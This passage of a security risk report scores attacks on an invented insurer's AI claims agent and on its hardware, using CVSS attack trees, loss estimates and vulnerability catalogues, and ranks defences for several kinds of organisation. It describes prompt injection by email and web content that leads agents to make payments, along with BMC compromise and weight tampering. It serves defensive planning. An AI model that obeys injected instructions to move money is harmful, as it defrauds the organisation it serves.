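| Privileges required (*PR*) | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (*UI*) | Must someone else do something? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

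"Local" usually means that the attacker can already run a program on the machine. The easiest possible step scores 3.9 and the hardest 0.1.

To choose the factors, the analyst looks for a published vulnerability with a CVE number (the standard identifier) that resembles the step, and copies its ratings. If several fit, the analyst uses the easiest to exploit. If none fits, as often happens with language models, the analyst adapts the ratings of a similar vulnerability and records the reasoning.

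The combined score for alternative steps is the maximum of their scores, because the attacker will choose the easiest. For joint or ordered steps it is the minimum, because the hardest step limits the attacker. The execution step takes its complexity from the majority of the preconditions, so it counts as complex if most ways of getting a foothold are complex, or if there is a tie.

The analyst adds impact only at the top of the tree. Confidentiality, integrity and availability (*C*, *I* and *A*) each get 0 for no harm, 0.22 for low harm or 0.56 for high harm:

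Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

The final score is the impact plus the path's exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. Adding impact only once avoids counting the same damage at several steps. It also lets the analyst reuse a step, such as a stolen login, in trees for different harms.

### The healthcare case

Nagaraja and Bahsi applied the method to a medical assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, retrieves health records and calls outside tools such as translators. They drew trees for three harms: interference with medical procedures, leaked records, and loss of access to records.

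In the tree for medical procedures, the prompt injection path has five alternative preconditions. An attacker could infect a user's computer (3.89), hijack an account (2.84), be a malicious user (2.84), intercept a web session (2.22) or steal an access key (2.07). The highest of these scores is 3.89. Four of the five preconditions have low complexity, so the injection itself also scores 3.89, as does the whole path. High harm to integrity adds 3.60, for a final score of 7.5.

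They then recalculated the path under four defence scenarios. Cost is a rank from 1 to 4 that reflects engineering work, new infrastructure, running effort and inconvenience to users.

| Scenario | Preconditions | Injection | Whole path | Final score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defences | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
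| Clean up the text and separate instructions from data | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all preconditions and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Protecting users' computers helps only a little because the attacker can hijack an account instead. Human approval, the most expensive control, doesn't improve the score when the attack's preconditions are already hard to meet, because those preconditions limit the attack path. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this an advantage because it discourages teams from paying twice for the same reduction. They would still keep human approval as a safeguard for high-impact actions.

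The best place to spend money depends on the attack path. For attacks on the software that coordinates the assistant's tasks, controlling only the execution step cut the score from 3.89 to 1.62, the same reduction as hardening every precondition.

### Four steps against the claims agent

The same formula can score both text and hardware attacks on the insurer. The ratings below are judgments about the invented example.

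| Step | *AV* | *AC* | *PR* | *UI* | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claimant emails a hidden instruction, which the agent processes automatically | Network | Low | None | None | 3.9 |
| An intruder uses a flaw that needs no login in a BMC on the public internet | Network | Low | None | None | 3.9 |
| Another customer causes a memory fault on a shared accelerator | Local | High | Low | None | 1.0 |
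| Someone attaches a device to the server's memory | Physical | High | None | None | 0.5 |

The first two rows each give 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The memory fault gives 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.05, and physical tampering gives 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.52.

If a person has to approve the agent's action, user interaction changes from "none" to "required" and the email's score falls to 2.8. Moving the BMC to a management network that outsiders can't reach changes its attack vector from "network" to "adjacent" and also lowers its score to 2.8. The scores match because CVSS happens to give both new ratings a weight of 0.62. An attack that needs an ordinary user account would also score 2.8.

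Suppose a wrongful payment could come from either the email or a memory fault that lets another customer take over the agent's server. The harm's exploitability is the higher of the two paths' scores, 3.9 for the email and 1.0 for the memory fault, so better memory protection would leave it at 3.9. Human approval of the agent's payments would lower the email path's score, and therefore the harm's exploitability, to 2.8. With high harm to integrity, the final score would drop from 7.5 to 6.5. The insurer should therefore deal with the email first.

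The email's low-complexity rating is debatable, however. Low complexity should mean that the attacker can expect repeated success, but the best models resist about 999 malicious emails in 1,000. Rating it as high complexity would reduce the score to 2.2, a bigger drop than human approval achieves. On the other hand, emails cost so little that an attacker can send thousands, and the formula has no factor for the number of attempts.

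### Where the scores mislead

Nagaraja and Bahsi scored 15 paths, and 13 of them received 7.5. They explain that they chose serious harms and easily reached systems and assumed no existing defences, and they warn that equal scores don't mean equal risks. They also cite Bahar and Wazan, who found that CVSS 3.1 scores vary too little between individual attacks on language models. The scores are therefore better for comparing defences on one path than for choosing between paths.

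The majority rule can lower a path's score because of defences that the attacker never meets. In the hospital, an attacker has to get into the channel that carries prompts, but anyone can email the insurer. Suppose the insurer adds "send an email" as a sixth precondition and hardens only the other five. The easiest precondition still scores 3.89. But three of the six now count as complex and three as simple, and the tie makes the injection complex. The path's score falls from 3.89 to 2.22, although an attacker who uses email faces the same system as before. Treating ties as complex makes the system look safer, although Nagaraja and Bahsi call it conservative. The insurer could avoid the problem by calculating each precondition's path separately and taking the highest score.

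The ratings also reflect the type of defence more than how well it works. Instructions and labels that separate outside text from commands raise attack complexity, which lowers the score from 3.9 to 2.2, while human approval lowers it only to 2.8. Yet in the tests by Shayoni and colleagues, some attacks got past warnings and labels, but none got past the check for an approval record. Another equally careful analyst could treat approval as a high privilege that the attacker lacks, which would lower its score to 1.2 and reverse the ranking.

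#### Attacks that cross from one component to another

CVSS 3.1 has a setting called scope, which records whether an attack on one component harms another under separate security control. Nagaraja and Bahsi keep it at "unchanged" because all the harms they consider occur within the medical assistant. This is reasonable for their case but fits hardware attacks poorly, because a program on the accelerator may take over the host computer.

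When scope changes, the formula uses different weights for privileges, calculates impact differently and multiplies the total by 1.08. For a memory fault that gives another customer full control of the host, these changes raise the score from 7.0 to 7.8.

Published ratings also disagree about scope. *CVE-2024-54085*, a summary of the record for AMI's BMC flaw, rates it 9.8 with scope unchanged, although whoever controls a BMC can usually control the server it manages. GCVE, another vulnerability database, lists 10.0, the score the flaw would get if the scope were changed. CVSS 4.0 replaces scope with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and for other systems the attacker can reach. Nagaraja and Bahsi suggest moving their trees to that version, which would suit hardware better.

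#### Detection, duration and limits on damage

Alerts, logs and audits don't change the score, because they don't make any single attack harder. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat them as useful additions outside the calculation. The score therefore leaves out one of the insurer's main controls against altered weights, comparing the agent's decisions with those of a separate machine.

The score also leaves out duration. A fraudulent email may produce one payment, while an intruder in the BMC may remain after the insurer reinstalls the operating system. Both steps score 3.9. Version 4.0 has an optional rating for how well a system recovers, but it is a supplemental metric and doesn't change the final score, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*.

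The £200 payment cap is probably the insurer's most useful control, but it doesn't change the score either, because Nagaraja and Bahsi hold impact fixed when they compare defences. Even if the insurer adjusted the impact rating, it could only choose none, low or high.

A shortage of accelerators can't be scored. The insurer could record high harm to availability, but a shortage caused by, for example, an earthquake in Taiwan has no attack vector and needs no privileges.

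#### Minimums are not probabilities

If an attacker needs two independent steps that each succeed half the time, both will succeed 25% of the time, but taking the minimum of the two success rates gives 50%. Banerjee and colleagues multiplied their three success rates to get 0.654, where the minimum would have been 0.82. The gap widens as a path gets longer. With ten independent steps at 50% each, all ten would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, but the minimum would still be 50%.

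The maximum rule, by contrast, underestimates the chance that an attack succeeds. If an attacker can try five independent routes that each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, but the rule gives 20%.

Exploitability isn't a probability. The email scores about seven times as high as physical tampering, but that doesn't mean there will be one tampered server for every seven malicious emails. Maximums and minimums have the advantage that the insurer can use them during design, before it has data on success rates.

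### Expected annual loss

To compare an email with a shortage, the insurer can estimate what each would cost in an average year:

Expected annual loss = *F* × *p* × *L*

*F* is the number of attempts or events a year, *p* is the chance that one succeeds, and *L* is the loss if it does. For a path with several steps, *p* is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

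This covers most of what the exploitability score leaves out. A payment cap reduces *L*, and so does detection, because it shortens the attack. If altered weights cost the insurer £1,000 a day in inflated repair bills, finding the problem after 90 days costs £90,000, while a weekly comparison with another machine limits the loss to about £7,000. A shortage needs no attacker, so *p* is 1. If one occurs every 20 years, lasts 60 days and costs £4,000 a day, the expected loss is 0.05 × 60 × £4,000, or £12,000 a year.

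The inputs are hard to find. The insurer can count suspicious emails in its logs, test its own agent to see how often attacks succeed, and ask the claims manager what an interruption would cost, but it will have almost no history of attacks on its BMCs. Ranges show that uncertainty, which a single figure would hide.

#### A rare hardware event against frequent injections

Suppose the insurer owns 40 servers with the same BMC firmware on one management network, so an intruder who breaks into one can disable them all. Suppose also that fraudsters regularly send the claims agent hidden instructions. Every input in this table is invented.

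| | Injections by email | All 40 BMCs compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 to 25,000, middle 5,000 | 0.02 to 0.5, middle 0.1 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% to 2.5%, middle 0.5% | 10% to 40%, middle 20% |
| Loss per success | £200 to £450, middle £300 | £200,000 to £5 million, middle £1 million |
| Annual loss from the middle values | £7,500 | £20,000 |
| Annual loss from all the lowest or all the highest values | £200 to £281,250 | £400 to £1 million |

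The loss per injection includes the time staff spend investigating, so it can exceed the £200 cap.

The ranges in the last row are too wide to be much help, and it is unlikely that all three inputs would be at their lowest or highest together. A common approach is to treat each range as the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a scale where equal distances represent equal multiples. If the inputs are independent, the 90% range for the annual loss runs from the middle value divided by *k* to the middle value multiplied by *k*:

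*k* = exp(½ × √[(ln *r*₁)² + (ln *r*₂)² + (ln *r*₃)²])

Each *r* is an input's highest value divided by its lowest. For injections, the three ratios are 25, 25 and 2.25, so *k* is about 10 and the range is roughly £700 to £76,000. For the BMCs, the ratios are 25, 4 and 25, so *k* is about 11 and the range is £1,900 to £216,000.

These are ranges around the middle value, but an expected loss is an average, which the most expensive outcomes pull upwards. The averages are about £20,000 for injections and £57,000 for the BMCs. The BMC event is probably the bigger risk, but under these assumptions injections still have about a 31% chance of costing more. An insurer that used only the middle values would be too confident about which risk is bigger.

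The losses would also differ in frequency. The middle values imply about 25 successful injections a year, which the insurer would notice and could budget for, but only one BMC disaster every 50 years. The insurer would have an 82% chance of going ten years without a BMC disaster, so doing so would be weak evidence that the estimate is too high. If a £5 million loss would put the company out of business, an average of £57,000 a year understates the problem. The insurer should set a separate limit on the largest single loss it can survive.

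The same calculation can put a value on a control. If isolating the management network cut the chance of success from 20% to 5%, it would save £15,000 a year at the middle values. Halving the success rate of injections would save £3,750. If isolation cost £5,000 a year, it would be worth buying on the middle estimate but not at the bottom of the 90% range, where it would save only about £1,400. Attempts and losses have the widest ranges for the BMC event, so better information about them would help more than a more precise success rate.

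### What evidence of real attacks adds

CVSS rates how bad a flaw could be, but many severe flaws are never exploited. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet threats, points out that an unexploited flaw rated 9.8 in obscure software is less dangerous than one rated 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days (GitHub, 2024). Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* introduces the June 2026 version, which scores more than 318,000 flaws. Its score for ranking exploited flaws above the rest improved from 0.514 to 0.633, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Empirical Security trains the model and sells support for it, but the scores are free.

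The company says that fixing every flaw rated 7.0 or higher on CVSS would mean fixing more than half of all published flaws. EPSS lets a team start with a much smaller group. The percentages in the new version of EPSS also match actual exploitation more closely, which matters to anyone who uses them in a calculation.

GCVE lists an EPSS score of 0.612 for AMI's BMC flaw. This is the chance that someone exploits the flaw somewhere, so the insurer can't use 61% as the chance of an attack on its own servers. It also shouldn't use 61% for *p*, because EPSS doesn't estimate whether an attempt against a particular company will work. A high score is a reason to raise the estimate of *F* and install the update sooner.

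CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue gives a simpler answer, since it lists a flaw only if there is evidence that attackers have used it. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions this year up to 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025. Most companies can still check that many flaws against their bill of materials. A flaw's absence from the list is weaker evidence than its presence, because attacks on firmware are hard to detect.

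In June 2026 CISA also changed how US federal agencies set their deadlines. Heaton (2026), in *CISA has stopped sending the weekly vulnerability list. Read this one instead*, lists the four questions in its directive:

- Can attackers reach the system from the internet?
- Have attackers already used the flaw?
- Can they fully automate the attack?
- Does it give them full or only partial control?

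The agency has three days to fix a known exploited flaw that gives full control of an internet-facing system, and it must also check for an intrusion. If nobody is exploiting a flaw in an internal system and attacks on it can't be automated, the fix may wait for the next planned upgrade. The deadlines in between are 14 and 60 days. CISA (2026) ended its weekly bulletin of flaws in September as part of the same move away from severity scores.

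NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records a deadline of 16 July 2025 for AMI's flaw, three weeks after it was added to the list. Under the new directive, an agency with an affected BMC on the internet would have three days. The rules don't bind an insurer in London, but it can still use the questions.

EPSS and CISA's list both depend on CVE numbers. A flaw in a particular product such as Copilot may get one, but the general tendency of models to obey text such as a sentence in a plumber's estimate has none. The insurer could still ask CISA's four questions about the claims agent. Outsiders can reach the agent by email, and attackers have used prompt injection and can automate it. A successful injection gives them only the agent's powers. Because there is no patch to install, the deadline would apply to reducing those powers.

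### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP publishes a scoring system designed for agents, the Agentic AI Core Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8, from March 2026, starts with a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do:

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (*S* / 10) × *T*] × *M*

*S* is the sum of ten factors, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. They include how freely the agent acts, how powerful its tools are, how long its memory lasts and whether it works with other agents. *T* is 1.00 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. *M* is 1.00 if defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong and the team has tested them.

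Suppose a prompt injection flaw in the claims agent has a CVSS 4.0 score of 6.9. The agent pays people without approval, takes instructions in ordinary language, varies in its answers and writes notes that later runs will read, so these four factors get 1 each. Limited tools, narrow use of context and incomplete logs get 0.5 each, and the remaining three factors get 0. The total is 5.5. With a working demonstration and no defences, the score is 6.9 + 3.1 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 8.6. Strong defences would reduce it to 5.7.

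The breakdown of the score is more useful than the total. If the agent's abilities add more to the score than the original flaw does, OWASP advises restricting the agent, because patching the flaw alone won't reduce the risk much. This advice suits prompt injection, where there may be nothing to patch.

The final scores cluster even more tightly than those of Nagaraja and Bahsi. Eight of OWASP's worked examples start with scores between 5.8 and 9.4 and end with scores between 8.9 and 10.0. OWASP tells users to rely on broad bands such as "high" and "critical", to treat scores within a band as equal, and never to average scores. The insurer therefore shouldn't multiply an AIVSS or CVSS score by an amount of money.

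Defences can reduce the score by at most a third. OWASP calls this limit provisional and says its designers set it by consensus. It reflects their view that agents always retain some unpredictable risk, but it is too low for controls outside the model. For example, cutting the maximum payment from £50,000 to £200 reduces the largest loss from one payment by 99.6%, however unpredictably the agent behaves.

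AIVSS is little help in scoring hardware attacks. Its worked example of a supply-chain attack is a compromised software library, and its ten factors describe the agent rather than the machine. The factors can also barely raise the score of a severe firmware flaw, which is already close to the maximum. AMI's flaw, at 10.0, gets the same score on the server that runs the claims agent as on one that stores old newsletters.

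## What different organisations should fix first

AMI's flaw gets the same score on both servers, but a company that owned both would fix the claims agent's server first. The best order of work depends on what an organisation runs, who is likely to attack it and which parts it can change by itself. Limiting what agents can do and keeping baseboard management controllers (BMCs) off the internet belong near the top of almost every list, because both take little work and each blocks several attack paths. After that, there are good arguments for working on either prompts or hardware next.

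### The case for starting with prompts

Anyone who can send an email can attack the claims agent. The attacker needs hardly any money and can try again a minute later.

People are also trying this outside laboratories. Google searched archives of the public web, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, for hidden instructions to AI systems. Detections of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple them in a year. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A fraudster would similarly want to push the claims agent into making a payment.

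However, most of the instructions Google found were pranks, advertising or attempts to keep AI systems away, and the few attempts to steal data were crude. Google searched for well-known phrases and couldn't see private email, so its results are a poor guide to the insurer's inbox. Finding a planted instruction also doesn't prove that any agent obeyed it.

A hijacked agent has only the powers its developers gave it. The argument for addressing prompt attacks first therefore supports reducing those powers more strongly than it supports buying a better injection detector.

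### The case for starting with hardware

An intruder who controls the payment computer's BMC can remove the payment cap, and reinstalling the operating system won't get rid of the intruder. Yakir Kadkoda of Lava, a security company, argues that many organisations have spent years protecting their cloud software while overlooking the infrastructure beneath it.

Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that Lava's researchers found 36,872 BMCs on the public internet, 24,650 of which gave out a password hash before login. The researchers judged that an attacker could recover about a third of those passwords from public word lists or predictable factory formats. One exposed login page showed a ransom note demanding 0.3 bitcoin.

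That note shows that someone got into one BMC. According to Techzine, the researchers say it doesn't prove large-scale exploitation. Prompt attacks are also far more frequent for a company whose agent reads strangers' email all day.

Hardware fixes also vary widely in difficulty. Blocking a BMC's port at the network edge may take an afternoon, but almost no buyer can check a chip for a backdoor. Organisations should therefore secure exposed BMCs before doing any work on injection detectors, and leave possible chip backdoors until nearly everything else is done.

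### Exposed systems and attacked systems

Most of the large numbers published in 2026 are counts of systems that strangers could reach. Moore's survey found 23,288 internet-connected devices that gave out password hashes. That is close to Lava's figure, so the scale of that exposure is fairly certain.

Exposure is common higher up as well. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) reports another Lava study, which found more than 2,000 servers at nearly 300 organisations publishing details of over 12,000 GPUs without requiring a login. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. Some owners may have meant their endpoints to be public, and neither count shows how many systems attackers have entered.

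Evidence of attacks is scarcer and more useful for setting priorities. On 9 November 2026 CISA added a flaw in GPUStack, which runs models across several GPU servers, to its catalogue of exploited flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *GPUStack-Lücke macht Angreifer zum Admin*, explains that the software treated any request that seemed to come from its own machine as the administrator's. A common web-server setup makes every internet request look that way. An attacker could then read stored passwords, create lasting access keys and run code without sending the model a prompt.

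Figures for ordinary breaches also support fixing reachable software that attackers already exploit before anything that only researchers have broken. In Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of breaches began with a software flaw and 48% involved a third party. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that software flaws had overtaken stolen passwords as the top entry point for the first time in the report's 19 years. The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025 and come from all industries, so they can't show how often attackers target AI systems.

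### Which attackers to plan for

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attackers into five tiers of "operational capacity" (OC). RAND is a US research organisation.

| Tier | People and time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | A hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | A hacker looking for easy targets |
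| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or an insider with fewer resources | Up to $1 million | A criminal gang or a disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | A foreign intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | A leading state's top-priority operation |

Most insurance claims fraudsters would be in OC1 or OC2. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* reports expert ratings of how feasible 44 kinds of attack are for each tier. The experts thought even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and weaknesses in the software supply chain. They rated compromising the hardware supply chain as much harder for OC1 and OC2, because it takes physical access, contacts in manufacturing or a long-term presence. An insurer can therefore reasonably worry more about how its own systems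 are configured than about tampering at a chip foundry.

RAND's ratings have two limits here. They concern theft, so the 2024 report leaves out prompt injection that doesn't run code, which is the kind most likely to cost the insurer money. Each rating also describes a single operation, so the ratings don't account for an attacker who gets thousands of chances by sending thousands of emails. RAND also warns that most operations by well-resourced states never become public, so counting known cases understates OC5 activity.

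### Controls that block several paths

| Control | Attack paths it blocks or limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions for every agent | Hidden instructions that request payments or other customers' records, and planted log entries that mislead an infrastructure agent | Misuse of the permissions that remain |
| Outbound network limits | A malicious model file that sends out passwords, or an agent that downloads an attacker's program | Records hidden in an ordinary reply to a claimant |
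| Isolated management network | Altered weights, a changed payment cap, or an intruder who survives a reinstall | A stolen administrator's login |
| Single-tenant hosts | Memory faults and timing leaks caused by neighbours, and escapes from a neighbour's virtual machine | Firmware changes left by a previous customer |

Single-tenant hosts matter even on accelerators that resist Rowhammer, because software flaws can also expose memory. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a flaw that let a virtual machine read its host's memory in live sandboxes at Vercel, a cloud company. Using the flaw to run code on the host worked only in laboratory tests.

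Narrow permissions are the best choice for an organisation that can implement only one of these four controls, because they require mostly developers' time and reduce the harm even from attacks nobody has thought of. None of the four controls helps if deliveries of accelerators stop.

### Priorities for five kinds of organisation

| Position | Layers it controls | Plausible attackers | What it can only demand by contract |
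|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a model API | Prompts, tools, permissions | OC1 to OC3 | Everything from the model downwards |
| Tenant on rented accelerators | The above, plus weights and serving software | OC1 to OC3, including neighbours | BMC isolation, memory protection, clean firmware |
| Company with its own servers | Everything except the making of parts and firmware | OC1 to OC3 | Firmware fixes, spare parts, delivery dates |
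| Accelerator cloud provider | Servers, networks, separation of customers | OC1 to OC4, including its own customers | Firmware fixes, evidence from chip makers |
| Frontier developer or defence user | Nearly everything, often including the building | OC3 to OC5 | Chip fabrication, parts and some cloud capacity |

#### Customer of a model API

1. Cut the agent's permissions and enforce payment limits outside the model. The insurer can do this without its provider's help, and it limits most attacks that begin with an email.
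2. Restrict where the application can send data. The provider can't see which destinations are legitimate.
3. Repeat the injection tests whenever the model changes. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that indirect injection isn't a problem that a team can solve and then leave.
4. Train staff to handle urgent claims during an outage. A second provider may rent from the same cloud company as the first.
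5. Ask for evidence about the provider's hardware. This comes last because a small customer will probably get only a standard audit report.

If the agent gains a tool that runs programs, isolating the machine that runs them should become the second priority. An insurer that holds diplomats' medical claims might attract OC4 attackers. If so, it should decide whether to use an API at all based on the evidence the provider gives about its hardware.

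#### Tenant on rented accelerators

1. Close every service that strangers can reach. Voltage Park, a GPU cloud company, had 71 public copies of NVIDIA's monitoring tool on its network, and Markovic reports that customers had deployed all of them. A provider's security team may never look at a tenant's own software.
2. Cut the agent's permissions, as an API customer would. This is second only because an open administrator's page would let a stranger bypass the agent.
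3. Rent a whole host, or at least find out the card type and whether error correction and the IOMMU are on.
4. Load only signed weights, in a format that can't run code.
5. Put BMC isolation and the cleaning of firmware between customers into the contract.

Renting a whole host should be the insurer's first fix if it shares an RTX A6000 with other customers, because researchers have used Rowhammer attacks on that card to take control of the host even with the IOMMU on. This is less urgent if the provider already gives each customer a separate machine.

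#### Company with its own servers

1. Take BMCs off the internet, put them on an isolated network and replace the factory passwords, even those unique to each machine. Help Net Security reports that recent Supermicro servers leave the factory with ten random capital letters, which eight GPUs could search completely in about an hour. Six more random letters would take the same GPUs roughly 35,000 years.
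2. Cut the agent's permissions. The application team can do this in the same week, so the two jobs don't compete for staff.
3. Limit who can reach the serving software. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) describes a flaw in software that reuses a model's earlier calculations. With no fix available, keeping strangers away from it was the main defence.
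4. List the firmware supplier and end-of-support date for every server, and plan replacements early.
5. Patch the network equipment that isolates the BMCs. KBY Technologies counted 22 Cisco flaws added to CISA's list this year by 27 November, up from 7 last year.

Isolating BMCs matters even if none are on the internet. Excluding decoys, about 2.5% of the internet devices that Moore scanned had known flaws that allowed an attack without a login, compared with 8.3% of devices inside companies. Moore suspects survivor bias, with many of the weakest devices already gone from the internet. An intruder who reaches the office network may therefore find easier targets there.

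If a server is near the end of its support and its replacement will take a year to arrive, ordering the replacement is urgent. A server that holds no sensitive data and can't take actions can wait, unless it shares a management network with one that can take actions.

#### Accelerator cloud provider

1. Isolate the BMCs and close the channel that lets customers' software control them. Lava's researchers tried two addresses at an American company that rents out whole GPU servers and recovered both factory passwords. The company then closed the exposure. Mitchell (2026), in *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*, adds that one compromised BMC could give an attacker a way into several customers' workloads.
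2. Separate customers. The provider should give each one a whole host where it can, and turn on error correction and the IOMMU elsewhere.
3. Check or rewrite the firmware before the next customer arrives.
4. Scan its own addresses for services that customers have left open and warn them, as Voltage Park did.
5. Make any change by an infrastructure agent depend on an approval outside the model.

Prompts are low on this list because customers write most of them. A provider that also sells access to models should move separate prompt caches for each customer up to second place. For a provider that rents out only whole machines, checking firmware between customers matters more than separating customers on one host.

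#### Frontier developer or defence user

1. Finish the quick jobs on the lists above. A state agency will use an exposed password if it finds one, and save its better methods for later.
2. Start the work that takes years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls meant to make resistance to OC5 attackers plausible by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because developers can't add them in a hurry.
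3. Reduce the number of people and agents that can reach valuable models or plans. The experts in RAND's workshop were most worried about human sources, including employees who let things slip in conversation.
4. Verify hardware from the order to the end of its life, with independent checks on arrival.
5. Test for rare changes in a model's behaviour, since a state may prefer a subtle alteration to a theft.

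RAND expects that protecting against OC4 and OC5 would change how an organisation works and might require government help. Few organisations should pay for that protection just to feel safe. A defence user that runs an openly published model should order its fixes differently. An enemy would gain nothing by stealing the weights, so verifying hardware and testing the model's behaviour should come before most secrecy measures.

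### When rules set the order

US federal civilian agencies had until 12 November to deal with the GPUStack flaw, three days after CISA listed it (Lee, 2026, *Weekly Security Brief*). A CISA directive from June 2023 gives agencies 14 days to remove an exposed management interface from the internet. Neither deadline binds insurers, but both are reasonable targets for them.

From December 2027, US law will bar federal agencies from buying certain products that contain chips from the Chinese companies SMIC, YMTC or CXMT. A defence supplier therefore has to trace the origin of its chips even if it considers prompt injection the greater danger.

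British regulators require larger insurers to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the longest disruption it can bear. Since March 2025 those insurers have had to show that they can stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions. If paying claims is an important service, the insurer has to plan for a loss of accelerators, however small the expected annual loss. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act adds audit rights and exit plans to contracts for critical technology, which could help an insurer with European operations get evidence from its cloud company.

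These rules are a minimum. An insurer could follow all of them and still let its agent send money to any account number it finds in an email.

### A joint exercise

The insurer can test its threat model by giving the application and infrastructure teams the same invented problem without telling them the cause. The cause is an intruder who used a baseboard management controller (BMC) to alter the model's weights and then reached the payment computer, whose BMC has the same password.

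| Time | What both teams learn | What the organisers look for |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent has approved 30 estimates from one plumbing firm | Someone pauses payments before anyone knows the cause |
| 9:45 | The emails contain no hidden instructions | Someone asks who could have changed the model |
| 10:45 | The payment cap has risen from £200 to £2,000 | The teams discover the shared password |
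| 11:30 | The cloud company removes the server, and a replacement will take six weeks | The claims manager starts processing urgent claims by hand |

The organisers should record how long each decision takes and who has authority to make it. They should also ask the cloud company a real question, such as who logged in to the BMC last week, because a contract that promises evidence is of little use if the answer takes a month. The next exercise should use a hidden instruction as the cause, so that the teams don't learn to assume the firmware is at fault.

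Technical tests should use a copy of the system with fake money. Nobody should try Rowhammer on a rented machine shared with other customers, so the exercise can assume the attack worked.

The number of successful attacks in the injection tests can be misleading. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a higher count may be one attack repeated, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. If 900 of 1,000 successful emails use the same trick in different words, the insurer has found one weakness 900 times. The testers should group attacks by how they work and use the next round to look for a new group.

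### When to change the order

Organisations should review the order of their fixes whenever they review the attack paths, after a failed exercise, and when they learn that attackers are exploiting a component on the bill of materials. CISA's list is a late warning for systems that strangers can reach. GPUStack's developers published their advisory on 31 July, 101 days before CISA listed the flaw.

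Difficulty ratings need their own review dates because AI is making flaws easier to find. The share of internet devices known to be open to attack without a login rose more than tenfold because of Moore's AI-assisted project, although the devices hadn't changed. A team that had rated such an attack "high complexity" in the spring would have been wrong by August. In September Moore's company, runZero, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC software that let attackers bypass the login, so other people could begin to study them.

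Verizon reports that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from months to hours. An update schedule based on the old interval will leave exposed machines unpatched for too long.

The team can check its ranking by assuming that each attack near the bottom of the list has become easy and seeing where it would then rank. If a memory fault on a shared accelerator would then threaten the payment system, the insurer should decide now which card or host it would move to. If the attack would still cause little harm, the team can leave its rank unchanged until the next review.
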